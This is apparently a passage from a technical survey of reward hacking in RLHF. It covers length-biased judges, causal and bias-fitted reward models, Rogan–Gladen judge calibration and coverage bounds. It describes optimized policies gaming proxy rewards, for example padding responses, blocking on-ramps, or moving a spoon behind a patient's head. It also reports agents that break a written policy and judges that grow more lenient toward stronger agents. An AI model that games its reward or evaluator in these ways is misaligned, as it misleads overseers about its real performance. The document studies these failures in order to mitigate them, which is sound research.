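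This kind of selection does harm where the proxy was already wrong about some group of responses, as in the worked example. Policy-gradient training can also fail because it changes parameters that many responses share. An update that makes one padded response more likely can make padding more likely everywhere, and long responses then reflect less effort than they did before.

### Definitions that name a policy

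*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking over all policies. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. One of its examples is a robot that can clean three equally important rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. The definition is very strict, because over all policies, including those that choose at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically.

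Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tied the definition to a single base policy instead, on the grounds that designers choose a proxy with some ordinary range of behavior in mind. Their definition has two parts:

- A reward function is a **correlated proxy** if its correlation with the true reward is positive over what the base policy does.
- **Reward hacking** occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

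The first part excludes reward functions unrelated to the goal, but it still allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount on behavior the base policy rarely shows. The second part sets a threshold, so a policy that improves only a little doesn't count as hacking.

The judge in the worked example has a correlation of 0.39, so it qualifies as a correlated proxy. Training at $\beta = 0.4$ raises the true average slightly, so it isn't reward hacking, but training at $\beta = 0.2$ just barely is. The correlation is the same in both cases, so an engineer can't use it to determine which value of $\beta$ is safe.

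Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments, including a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow. The proxy was average speed, and the true reward was the negative of total commuting time. Under ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The optimized cars blocked the highway on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved freely while everyone else waited. In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but the correlation broke down after optimization. In the language-model environment, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, its median fell from 16.37 to 9.16. They also derive a penalty for departing from the base policy that limits the loss of true reward.

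Volodin and colleagues earlier built a small example where the data-collecting policy determines which feature looks reliable. Two states lead to the same reward. A random policy often reaches the first, but the second takes $n$ particular choices in a row, so the chance of reaching it shrinks as $1/2^n$. One feature signals the reward in both states but fails at random with probability $p$. The other is a perfect signal in the common state but is absent in the rare one.

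Suppose a fraction $q$ of the episodes that earn the reward pass through the rare state. A proxy that relies on the noisy feature has an average squared error of $p$, and one that relies on the other feature has an average squared error of $q$. If $p$ is 1% and $q$ is 0.1%, the second feature looks ten times better, and more data from the same random policy only makes that comparison more certain. But if a policy always heads for the rare state, a proxy that relies on the second feature is wrong in every episode.

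Their remedy is to define the right causal model $G$ as the one with the smallest error under the worst policy:

$$G^* = \arg\min_G \max_\pi L_\pi(G)$$

where $L_\pi(G)$ is the model's prediction error on data from policy $\pi$. This choice accepts a little noise everywhere to avoid a feature that fails badly somewhere. Nobody can test every policy, so in practice they used a finite sequence of them, and trained agents specifically to reach situations that would expose errors in the current model.

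### Learned rewards that pass their tests

The same failure appeared in rewards learned from preferences before most work on it focused on language models. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted reward models to 52,326 comparisons on each of three simulated robot tasks. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

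| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon toward the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to use the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which falls as the spoon approaches and keeps falling after it passes the mouth. In the recorded attempts, signed distance worked almost as well as absolute distance. The trained robot moved the spoon toward the patient's head and even behind it.

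Tien and colleagues ruled out a weak training algorithm as the cause of the low success rates. The failing feeding policy received a learned reward of 277, while the successful one received 124, so training had found behavior that the reward model scored highly. Performance on the reaching task improved sharply when they removed irrelevant inputs such as joint velocities. Across their experiments, a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor predictor of the resulting policy's performance, and sometimes the more accurate reward model produced the worse policy.

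### Reward models designed to ignore a feature

If an unwanted arrow runs from length to the score, one response is to build a reward model without it. The usual standard comes from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), a paper on predictors that should survive deliberate changes to their input. Applied to a reward model, it requires

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$ of the feature, where $T(z)$ is the prompt and response as they would have been with the feature at $z$.

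Checking this invariance directly requires rewritten responses, such as the pairs Xu and colleagues used. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) considered such rewriting too hard to rely on, so they imposed the weaker condition that scores have the same distribution at every length. They sorted responses into length bins and added to the usual training loss a penalty that grows with the difference between the bins' score distributions. They acknowledge that, on their causal graph, this condition follows from invariance but doesn't guarantee it.

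A test of the method on flattery used a dataset in which the preferred answer opened with "Yes, you are right." in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer did in the other 20%. After training on an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses on 92.67% of test prompts. The basic penalty reduced this share to 62.64%, and applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses reduced it to 19.78%.

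The second version did worse on IMDB film reviews altered so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as music. It reduced the average size of the bias from 18.2 to 6.2 points, but its accuracy in classifying reviews that mentioned the concept as positive or negative fell from 73.9% to 57.6%. The basic penalty reduced the bias less, to 11.7 points, but raised accuracy to 88.0%.

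Neither version can be right everywhere, partly because true reward can itself correlate with length. In the effort-padding model, true reward equals effort, which correlates with length at 0.71, so the true reward fails the independence test. A linear score passes only if it is a multiple of $e - u$. That score also correlates with true reward at 0.71, no better than raw length does, and it rewards cutting harmless padding. A policy trained on it would become terse for no benefit. Fein and colleagues found that recent reward models penalize verbose correct answers, which looks like the same mistake.

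The second version of the penalty lets scores rise with length to the extent that preferred responses are longer. This suits this model better, but it may be a worse fit for a different causal graph. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* warns that a method suited to one causal structure may not work for another.

Both versions also need someone to name the feature in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their model, CausalRM, compresses a response's internal representation into two parts, "causal" and "non-causal", and computes the score from the causal part alone. A second network predicts the human preference from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the representation to make those predictions fail. Other terms in the loss limit how much information the causal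 part holds and require the two parts together to reconstruct the original representation.

They compared it with an ordinary reward model and two published alternatives, GoalRM and InfoRM. GoalRM learns representations by contrasting preferred and rejected responses, and InfoRM limits the information in a single representation.

| Reward model | Accuracy on math preference pairs | Policy's math accuracy after training | Accuracy lost in the prefix test (points) |
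|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% | 11.4 |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 8.9 |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 4.0 |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 1.7 |

The policy started at 66.9%. The four reward models' accuracies are within four points of each other, but the policies trained on them span 26 points, which agrees with what Tien and colleagues found in robots. The prefix test used dialogue data, and in the training set 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones began with a stock phrase. CausalRM's average score also hardly varied with length among correct math solutions.

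The training objective doesn't fully explain these good results. It moves whatever predicts preferences into the causal part and out of the non-causal part. If length or a stock phrase predicts preferences in the data, it therefore belongs in the causal part, whether or not it causes those preferences. The limit on information may be a large part of the explanation, since InfoRM also has one and lost only 4.0 points in the prefix test. But it can't be the whole explanation, because InfoRM's policy collapsed.

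Preference data can't show which features are spurious. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they define "true" causality as what the user believes to be true. The data also can't show that the chosen features capture everything that matters to quality, or that raters with different tastes saw the same kinds of response. A sample can show which combinations of features are missing. The 200 labels in the worked example include only four padded responses, so positivity barely holds.

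### When length does add value

Treating length as purely spurious can be wrong too. In the worked example, medium responses are better than short ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give an example in which summaries should be more concise than creative writing. A reward model that ignored length would miss real differences in quality, and a single length penalty for all prompts would be wrong for at least one of those two tasks.

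The effort-padding model can include this if each unit of $u$ is worth $\alpha$, so that $R = e + \alpha u$. The fitted slope becomes $(1+\alpha)/2$, and two more units of $u$ change the true reward by $2\alpha$.

| Value of a unit of $u$ | Fitted slope | Predicted gain from two units | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (useful context) | 0.75 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| 0 (harmless filler) | 0.50 | +1.0 | 0 |
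| −0.5 (annoying filler) | 0.25 | +0.5 | −1.0 |

The slope of quality on length stays positive as long as a unit of filler does less harm than a unit of effort does good, so a positive correlation between length and quality is weak evidence that adding length would help. To decide between the rows, we need true labels on responses in which effort and the other material vary separately.

### Errors that do little harm

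Not every mistaken score pulls a policy off course. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, examine which responses gain probability under policy-gradient training. In their simplest setting there is one prompt, exact gradients, no KL penalty and no shared features between responses. The logit of a response, its log-probability before normalization, then changes at the rate

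$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}_t(y) = \pi_t(y)\,A_t(y)$$

where $A_t(y)$ is the response's proxy score minus the policy's current average. Of two responses with equal scores, one that is ten times as common gets ten times the push. This gives a concrete meaning to the cheaper route in the effort-padding model: training first strengthens whatever well-scored behavior the policy already shows often.

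If we treat each class in the worked example as a single response, the medium class's logit initially rises at $0.28 \times 0.135 = 0.038$ and the padded class's at $0.02 \times 0.385 = 0.008$. Medium responses therefore gain probability faster at first, and true reward rises. As the average score approaches 0.70, the medium class's advantage disappears, but the padded class still has an advantage of 0.25, so it keeps gaining probability and true reward falls. This reproduces the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

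Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by their effect on this process.

| Error in the proxy | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| Wrong score, but below the policy's initial average | Little, unless the response is the best one |
| Wrong score for a response that the policy almost never writes | Little, for a limited training time |
| Low score for a common, mediocre response | Can speed up progress |
| Middling score for a common, bad response | Can slow progress |
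| Higher score for a bad response than for the best one | Can cause reward hacking |

The helpful error in the third row rests on a theorem. Suppose there is one best response $y_\star$ and one mediocre response that beats the policy's initial average, while all others fall below that average. Let $t_\star$ be the time that training on the true reward needs to get within a small margin of the best reward. Let $t_\star^{\text{no-med}}$ be the time needed with a proxy that gives the mediocre response the lowest possible score and is otherwise correct. For any $T$, if the initial probability of $y_\star$ is small enough, then

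$$t_\star - t_\star^{\text{no-med}} \ge T$$

In the proof, when the mediocre response starts out much more common than the best response $y_\star$, its logit grows faster despite its smaller advantage. The best response then loses probability until the policy almost always writes the mediocre one. Gradients are then tiny, so escaping takes a long time. If $y_\star$ has initial probability $p$, training takes time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$ with the true reward and at most order $p^{-1}$ with the faulty proxy. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, but slowly. Ignoring constants, it is about three when $p$ is one in a million.

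The second row of the table seems to contradict the worked example, in which errors on a class with a 2% share ruin the policy. The difference is training time. Shang and colleagues prove that the policies trained on the proxy and on the true reward stay within total variation distance $\epsilon$ of each other up to time $T$ if the mis-scored responses start with a probability of at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,\exp(10B^2T)}$$

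Here $\Delta$ is the largest error and $B$ is the largest length of a feature vector. Suppose the judge is wrong only on padded responses, by 0.65, and take $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The guarantee then holds only until $T \approx 0.27$, before any class's share has moved by half a percentage point. The bound may be very loose, so the error could stay harmless for longer, but not indefinitely, because the padded class has the highest proxy score.

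Shang and colleagues also tested whether their categories help evaluate reward models. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again using a separate reward model as the true reward. A modified accuracy measure, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when the worse responses all score below the policy's average, usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy. Weighting the comparisons by how likely the policy was to write the responses didn't consistently help. Even the modified measure's rank correlation with the true gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

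## Why a correction fitted before training stops holding

Before training, a team can use expert labels to fit a correction for its judge's length bias, then apply it to every score. The correction will match the experts on the labeled responses, but training changes which responses the policy writes. The correction can fail on the new responses because the team had few labels for responses like them, because it assumed the wrong relationship between length and the judge's error, or because the judge makes different errors on the new policy's writing, even at the same length.

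### Subtracting a fitted line

The simplest correction is a length penalty, which subtracts a constant times the response's length from its score. Regressing the judge's score on length gives a poor constant, as the worked example showed. A team with expert labels can fit the judge's error instead:

1. For each labeled response, subtract the expert's score from the judge's score.
2. Fit a straight line to these gaps as a function of length.
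3. During training, subtract the line's value from every score the judge gives.

If the three classes in the worked example have lengths 1, 2 and 3, the line fitted to the 200 labels has a slope of 0.159 and an intercept of −0.168.

| Class | Judge minus expert | Value of the line | Corrected score | True reward | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | −0.010 | 0.510 | 0.50 | +0.010 |
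| Medium | 0.10 | 0.149 | 0.551 | 0.60 | −0.049 |
| Long-padded | 0.65 | 0.308 | 0.642 | 0.30 | +0.342 |

The correction reduces error on the labeled responses, but padded responses still rank first, so training still favors them. On those labeled responses, the average corrected score equals the experts' average of 0.524, the root-mean-square error falls from 0.106 to 0.056, and the remaining error is uncorrelated with length.

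| Training | Long-padded share | Corrected judge's average | True average | True average with the uncorrected judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 6% | 0.533 | 0.523 | 0.466 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 17% | 0.549 | 0.504 | 0.327 |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 84% | 0.626 | 0.344 | 0.300 |

At $\beta = 0.1$ the correction prevents nearly all the damage. It reduces the padded class's lead over the medium class from 0.25 to 0.09, but reducing $\beta$ by a factor of about 2.7 restores the original odds between the two classes. At $\beta = 0.02$ the corrected judge's score is 0.626, while the true value is 0.344. The correlation between the remaining error and length was zero on the labeled responses and is now 0.91.

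### Few labels and a curved bias

The line fails partly because the bias is curved. The judge's error rises by 0.10 from short to medium responses and by 0.55 from medium to padded ones, so no straight line fits all three classes. Short and medium responses supply 196 of the 200 labels, so least squares keeps the line close to them and misses the padded class by 0.342.

The shortage of labels is a separate problem. If the team had labeled only 50 responses, there would be a 36% chance that none were padded. In that case, the line would have a slope of 0.10 and fit every label exactly, but it would predict an error of 0.20 for padded responses instead of 0.65. Their corrected score would be 0.75, still the highest of the three.

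A quadratic curve can pass through all three gaps, and subtracting it would recover the true rewards in this example. Its value for padded responses would be based on four labels. If training produced longer responses, of length 4, the quadratic would predict a judge error of 1.65, while the line would predict 0.47. Without labels at that length, we couldn't tell which prediction was closer.

### Learning the shape of the length bias

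Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, replace the line with a learned curve. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model on preference pairs and leave its length bias in place.
2. Train a small network that sees only a response's length to produce outputs that correlate as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores.
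3. Retrain the reward model to predict the preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's output. The two models take turns, eight training steps each, so that the curve follows the bias as it changes.

The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. In the worked example, by contrast, the bias grows faster at greater lengths. With this curve, a line fitted mostly to short responses would subtract too much from long ones and push the policy toward terse answers. In a preprint of the same paper, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) reported that the scores of long outputs varied randomly and were less closely related to length. The curve is therefore probably least reliable for long responses, which training against a biased reward model tends to produce.

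The FiMi-RM paper compares its method with a length penalty and with ODIN, a 2024 method that gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and uses the correlation with length to separate them. Correlation measures only linear dependence. In the worked example, the corrected judge's error has zero correlation with length but is still 0.342 on padded responses.

| Reward model (Qwen2.5-7B) | Accuracy when the preferred response is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Win rate, best-of-8 | Win rate, DPO |
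|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 58.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 58.9% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 62.2% |

GPT-4 judged the win rates against the model before this training, and they are statistically adjusted for length. DPO stands for Direct Preference Optimization. FiMi-RM has the highest win rates and the smallest gap between the two accuracies.

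These experiments don't show whether the correction still holds after a policy trains on the corrected scores. Best-of-8 selects among the outputs of a fixed model, and for DPO the reward model relabeled 8,000 existing pairs. The reward model never had to score what a policy wrote after training on its scores. FiMi-RM also fits the reward model's scores rather than their gap from expert labels, so it treats everything in the score that rises with length as bias. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may actually prefer more detailed answers.

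### Training pairs that separate length from content

Another approach changes the reward model's training data. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, create pairs in which only length or only content differs. This resembles the paired rendering that Xu and colleagues use to measure bias, but here the pairs are for training:

1. Take a pair in which the reward model prefers a longer response $A$ to a shorter response $B$.
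2. Have a language model rewrite each response at the other's length without changing its meaning. If more than half of the resulting comparisons reverse the preference, treat the original preference as length bias.
3. For those pairs, train the reward model to prefer $B$ to the shortened version of $A$.
4. Also train it to prefer $A$ to a version of the same length with worse content.

By this test, 47% of 49,861 pairs showed length bias. Kim and colleagues had selected pairs whose preferred response was longer, so this percentage isn't an estimate for preference data in general.

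Kim and colleagues trained policies against the new reward models with PPO, which tests the correction on a policy that changes during training. Against Llama-2-7B-chat, the length-adjusted win rate was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for a policy trained on the original reward model, and the average response was 45% shorter. They also rebuilt ODIN on their own base model. The policy trained with it also produced short responses, but its win rate was 12.2%, below the 17.0% of the policy before PPO.

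The reward models were weak. On pairs where people preferred a much shorter response, the original model was correct 24.9% of the time and the retrained one 49.3%. Retraining removed a strong bias toward longer responses but left the model no better than chance on these pairs. The labels in step 3 also come from a reward model's outputs at equal length, with no new human judgment, so any other bias in that model passes into the training data.

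The method assumes that a response divides into content and length, that a rewrite can change one without the other, and that any preference between two responses of equal length reflects content. A confident tone would violate the last assumption, because it can raise a score without changing the length.

The same problem affects a correction that is exact for every length when the team fits it. In the worked example, subtracting 0.10 from medium responses is right for the reference policy. Suppose training makes the policy's medium responses sound more confident, and the judge now scores them 0.25 too high. The correction then leaves an error of 0.15, which the team can't detect from the old labels. Correcting for length may even encourage such a change, because a policy that no longer gains score from length can still gain it from a confident tone. Neither more labels from the reference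 policy nor a better curve would help, because the judge's error at a given length now depends on which policy wrote the response.

### Adjusting a success rate for known errors

Some judges give only a pass or a fail, and teams use the share of passes to track progress. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction for that share in 1978, for use in medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

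Let $p$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge passes, and $f$ the share of real failures that it passes. The judge then reports a success rate of

$$s = t\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p$$

Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen adjustment:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{s - f}{t - f}$$

The denominator, called the Youden index $J$, measures how well the judge separates successes from failures. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes both at the same rate. Suppose a judge passes 90% of successes and 30% of failures, so $J = 0.6$. If half the responses are successes, it passes 60% of all responses, and the adjustment gives the true rate, $(0.6-0.3)/0.6 = 0.5$.

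To use the formula, a team estimates $t$ and $f$ on responses with human labels. Lee and colleagues show that the adjusted rate stays unbiased when the labeled set and the test set contain different shares of good responses, whereas several other corrections become biased. But $t$ and $f$ must be the same in both sets, an assumption Lee and colleagues justify by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt throughout.

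The adjustment also doesn't change which responses training favors, though it can correct a reported success rate. Used as a training reward, it rescales every pass and fail in the same way, which has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $J$. The adjustment saves labels only if the judge is accurate. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbots, and for every one, estimating the success rate directly from the human labels would have given a lower variance.

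### Errors that depend on who wrote the output

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested whether a fixed judge's error rates stay the same when the system it evaluates improves. The systems were coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing software. Li used 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and 250 of its issues. The submissions all ran the same simple agent program, mostly with different models. Before collecting verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive model versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

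Each judge saw an issue and an agent's patch and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. The software project's tests supplied the true labels, which the judges didn't see. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable partway through, so the main analysis uses the other three judges and 8,743 patches.

The judges passed many patches that failed the tests, and the rate varied widely between agents.

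| Judge | Failed patches passed, median agent | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% |

Agents may fail on different issues, so Li also compared failed patches for the same issue. The judges passed failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. The rank correlation between an agent's true success rate and this excess averaged 0.82. The judges also passed more of the stronger agents' successful patches, but that rate rose more slowly, so the Youden index fell as agents improved. In a follow-up with eight submissions built on another agent program, OpenHands, the correlation was 0.94, although the issues were the same 250.

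Li's agents were successive releases, not checkpoints of one training run. Training against a judge directly rewards whatever the judge wrongly passes, so the judge's errors might change faster during training than they did across releases, but Li's study didn't measure this. The comparison is also observational, since releases differ in many ways besides ability.

The true labels are uncertain too, since some of the judges' apparent errors may be faults in the tests. A separate model, GPT-5.5, reviewed 175 patches that failed the tests but passed most judges, and it disagreed with the tests on 23.4% of them. The disagreement rate didn't rise with agent ability, so test faults probably don't explain the trend. Li has prepared 489 patches for human review, but no one has graded them yet. Li is the only author and keeps the code and data private. GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, helped with the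 analysis and drafting.

The cause of the trend is still unknown. Li suspected that an agent's closing message might persuade the judges, and tested this by randomly adding such messages to the patches. The messages didn't measurably increase the share of failed patches that the judges passed.

The cause was easier to see in a smaller comparison of customer-service agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 71.1% of retail tasks and GPT-4o completed 62.0%, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher. The written policy forbade agents from messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The true reward checked only the final state of the database, while the judge was instructed to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. The judge cited this rule in 31.7% of its rejections of Claude's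 successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's.

### Why reusing the old calibration makes things worse

Suppose a team has labels for an old version, marked $o$, and wants to compare it with a new version, marked $n$. The true improvement is $D = p_n - p_o$. Li breaks the judge's error in measuring it into two parts. The first is the change in the judged success rate that comes only from the change in the judge's error rates:

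$$\delta = (t_n - t_o)\,p_n + (f_n - f_o)(1 - p_n)$$

The new version's judged rate is then $s_n = f_o + J_o\,p_n + \delta$, where $J_o = t_o - f_o$. Subtracting the old version's judged rate and the true improvement gives the comparison error:

$$(s_n - s_o) - D = \delta - (1 - J_o)\,D$$

The last term is attenuation. If a judge's error rates are constant, the improvement it measures is only a fraction $J_o$ of the true improvement. When two versions are close, $D$ is small, so $\delta$ makes up most of the error.

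If the team applies the Rogan–Gladen adjustment with the old error rates, its estimate for the new version is

$$\hat{p}_n = \frac{s_n - f_o}{J_o} = p_n + \frac{\delta}{J_o}$$

The adjustment removes the attenuation but divides $\delta$ by $J_o$, the judge's old discriminating power. For example, suppose the true success rate rises from 60% for the old version to 62% for the new one. The judge passes 90% of successes from both versions, but it passes 60% of the old version's failures and 70% of the new version's. The judged success rate then rises from 78% to 82.4%, or 4.4 points. Here $\delta$ is 3.8 points and $J_o$ is 0.3, so the new version's adjusted success rate is 74.7%. The unadjusted rate overstates the improvement by 2.4 points, and the adjusted rate overstates it by 12.7 points.

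In Li's data, reusing the old version's calibration increased the average absolute error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made the error worse in 59 of 60 combinations of judge and version pair. Some of that increase would happen even with stable error rates, because dividing by a small $J_o$ also magnifies sampling noise. When Li simulated judges whose error rates for each issue were the same for every agent, the adjustment multiplied the error by 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 for the real judges.

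The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. In 24.6% of Li's bootstrap resamples, at least one old Youden index was zero or negative, which left the adjustment undefined. On the patches Claude Opus 5.5 had judged before the outage, the increase was much smaller, from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

The unadjusted judges affected decisions less than these errors might suggest. In 11 of 60 cases, the judges and the tests disagreed about whether a new version was better. In eight, the judge's scores showed a significant improvement where the tests were inconclusive, and in the other three they missed a real one. The simulated judges disagreed with the tests more often, in about a third of cases. Real judges tend to score stronger agents more leniently, which partly offsets the attenuation.

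### What a fresh audit costs

Many teams check a judge by periodically re-scoring a fixed set of labeled outputs. This detects changes in the judge, but not the errors it makes on outputs from a new version of the policy. The result depends only on the judge and the fixed set, so if neither changes, it stays the same whatever the new version writes. Li credits the formal proof of this to an earlier 2026 paper by Y. Li. In the worked example, re-scoring the 200 labeled responses would show an average error of 0.041 at every stage of training.

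Li instead recommends a paired audit. The team draws tasks at random, gets true labels for both versions on each task, and uses the judge's verdicts on all the tasks to make the estimate more precise. If the team fixes the weight on the judge's verdicts in advance, random sampling keeps the estimate unbiased even if the judge's errors differ between versions. Li suggests a rough minimum of 40 tasks, because smaller audits gave confidence intervals that were too narrow.

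The judge saves few labels in such an audit. With 80 labeled tasks, the average confidence interval for the difference between two coding agents was 14.9 points wide without the judge and 14.2 with it. For a test with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks needed to detect a difference $\Delta$ is roughly

$$n \approx 7.85\;\frac{(d - \Delta^2)(1 - \rho^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

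where $d$ is the share of tasks on which the two versions' outcomes differ, and $\rho$ is the correlation between judged and true differences. If $d$ is 25% and $\Delta$ is 5 points, the team needs 778 tasks without a judge. A judge with $\rho = 0.46$, the median in Li's data on web-browsing agents, reduces that to 613. At the coding judges' median of 0.21, the team would still need about 740. These figures are for performance on future tasks. To compare two versions only on a fixed pool of 300 tasks, the team would need to label 217 of them without a judge and 202 with the better one.

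## How much coverage a correction needs

Auditing each new version of a policy takes hundreds of labels, so a team would rather reuse the labels it has. Whether those are enough depends on how much of the policy's current output the labeled distribution contains. Several formal conditions specify how much is needed. The weakest always holds for a language model but protects it very little, and the strongest is almost impossible to check.

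### Four conditions, from weakest to strongest

Let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the labeled distribution, which in the worked example is the reference policy. All four conditions concern the ratio $\pi/\mu$, the probability of a response under the current policy divided by its probability under the labeled distribution. After training on the uncorrected judge at $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is 0.22 for short responses, 1.6 for medium ones and 19.7 for padded ones.

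| Condition | Requirement | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared support | $\mu > 0$ wherever $\pi > 0$ | A correction that is exact on everything $\mu$ can produce is exact for $\pi$ |
| Bounded average ratio | $C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\pi/\mu]$ is at most some number $c$ | The average error under $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{c}$ times the root-mean-square error on the labeled distribution |
| Bounded maximum ratio | $\pi/\mu$ never exceeds some number $B$ | The mean squared error under $\pi$ is at most $B$ times that on the labeled distribution |
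| Coverage of every reachable policy | The same $B$ works for every policy that training could produce | The guarantee holds whichever policy training returns |

Each condition implies the ones above it, because an average can't exceed a maximum, and the average ratio is infinite if the policy produces something that $\mu$ never does.

Shared support is enough only with unlimited labels, because a correction fitted on a finite sample always has some error. The other conditions limit how much that error can grow as the policy changes.

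### The main bound

Let $g(x,y)$ be the error left after the correction, meaning the corrected score minus the true reward. We know something about $g$ on the labeled distribution and want its average under the policy. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu$ turns one average into the other, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the ratio from the error:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]\right| = \left|\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,g\right]\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\right)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[g^2]} \;=\; \sqrt{C(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[g^2]}$$

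The last step holds because averaging $(\pi/\mu)^2$ over $\mu$ is the same as averaging $\pi/\mu$ over $\pi$.

In the worked example, the linear length correction leaves a root-mean-square error of 0.056 on the labeled distribution. Training on the corrected judge at $\beta = 0.02$ moves the shares to 4% short, 12% medium and 84% padded, so

$$C(\pi) = \frac{0.04^2}{0.70} + \frac{0.12^2}{0.28} + \frac{0.84^2}{0.02} \approx 35$$

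The bound is then 0.33, and the actual average error is 0.28. Nearly all of $C(\pi)$ comes from the padded class.

This bound is close, although bounds of this kind are often far too pessimistic. Cauchy–Schwarz is an equality when the error is proportional to the ratio, and training on a proxy pushes toward that case. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, and the score includes the error, so the most overrated responses tend to end up with the largest ratios.

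The same calculation for the uncorrected judge, whose root-mean-square error on the labeled distribution is 0.106, shows how quickly old labels lose their value.

| $\beta$ | KL (nats) | $C(\pi)$ | What 200 labels are worth | Bound on average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 1.1 | 181 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 119 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | 8.5 | 23 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
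| 0.05 | 3.35 | 41 | 5 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The fourth column is the effective sample size, $n/C(\pi)$. If a team estimates the judge's average error under the new policy by weighting each old label by $\pi/\mu$, the variance of the estimate is roughly $C(\pi)$ times what it would be with the same number of fresh labels from that policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, the 200 old labels are about as informative as 23 new ones, even though the KL divergence is only 1.16 nats.

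The bound uses the mean squared error over the whole labeled distribution, but a team can only estimate this error from its own labels. If it had only 50 labels and none were for padded responses, the fitted line's measured error would be zero, and so would the bound for every policy, even though the line would still be wrong by 0.45 on padded responses. When rare responses account for most of the error, the bound depends most on the part of the error that the labels estimate least reliably.

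### The bound inside a full RLHF objective

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove the same inequality as one part of a larger result. They bound the gap between the objective a team measures during training, using a learned reward and a finite sample, and the objective it would measure with the true reward and unlimited data. Their bound has three parts:

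1. **Sampling error**, which shrinks as the team scores more prompts and more responses per prompt.
2. **Reward shift**, which is $\sqrt{C(\pi)}$ times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution.
3. **Clipping error**, which arises because many implementations cap the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at some threshold when they estimate the KL penalty.

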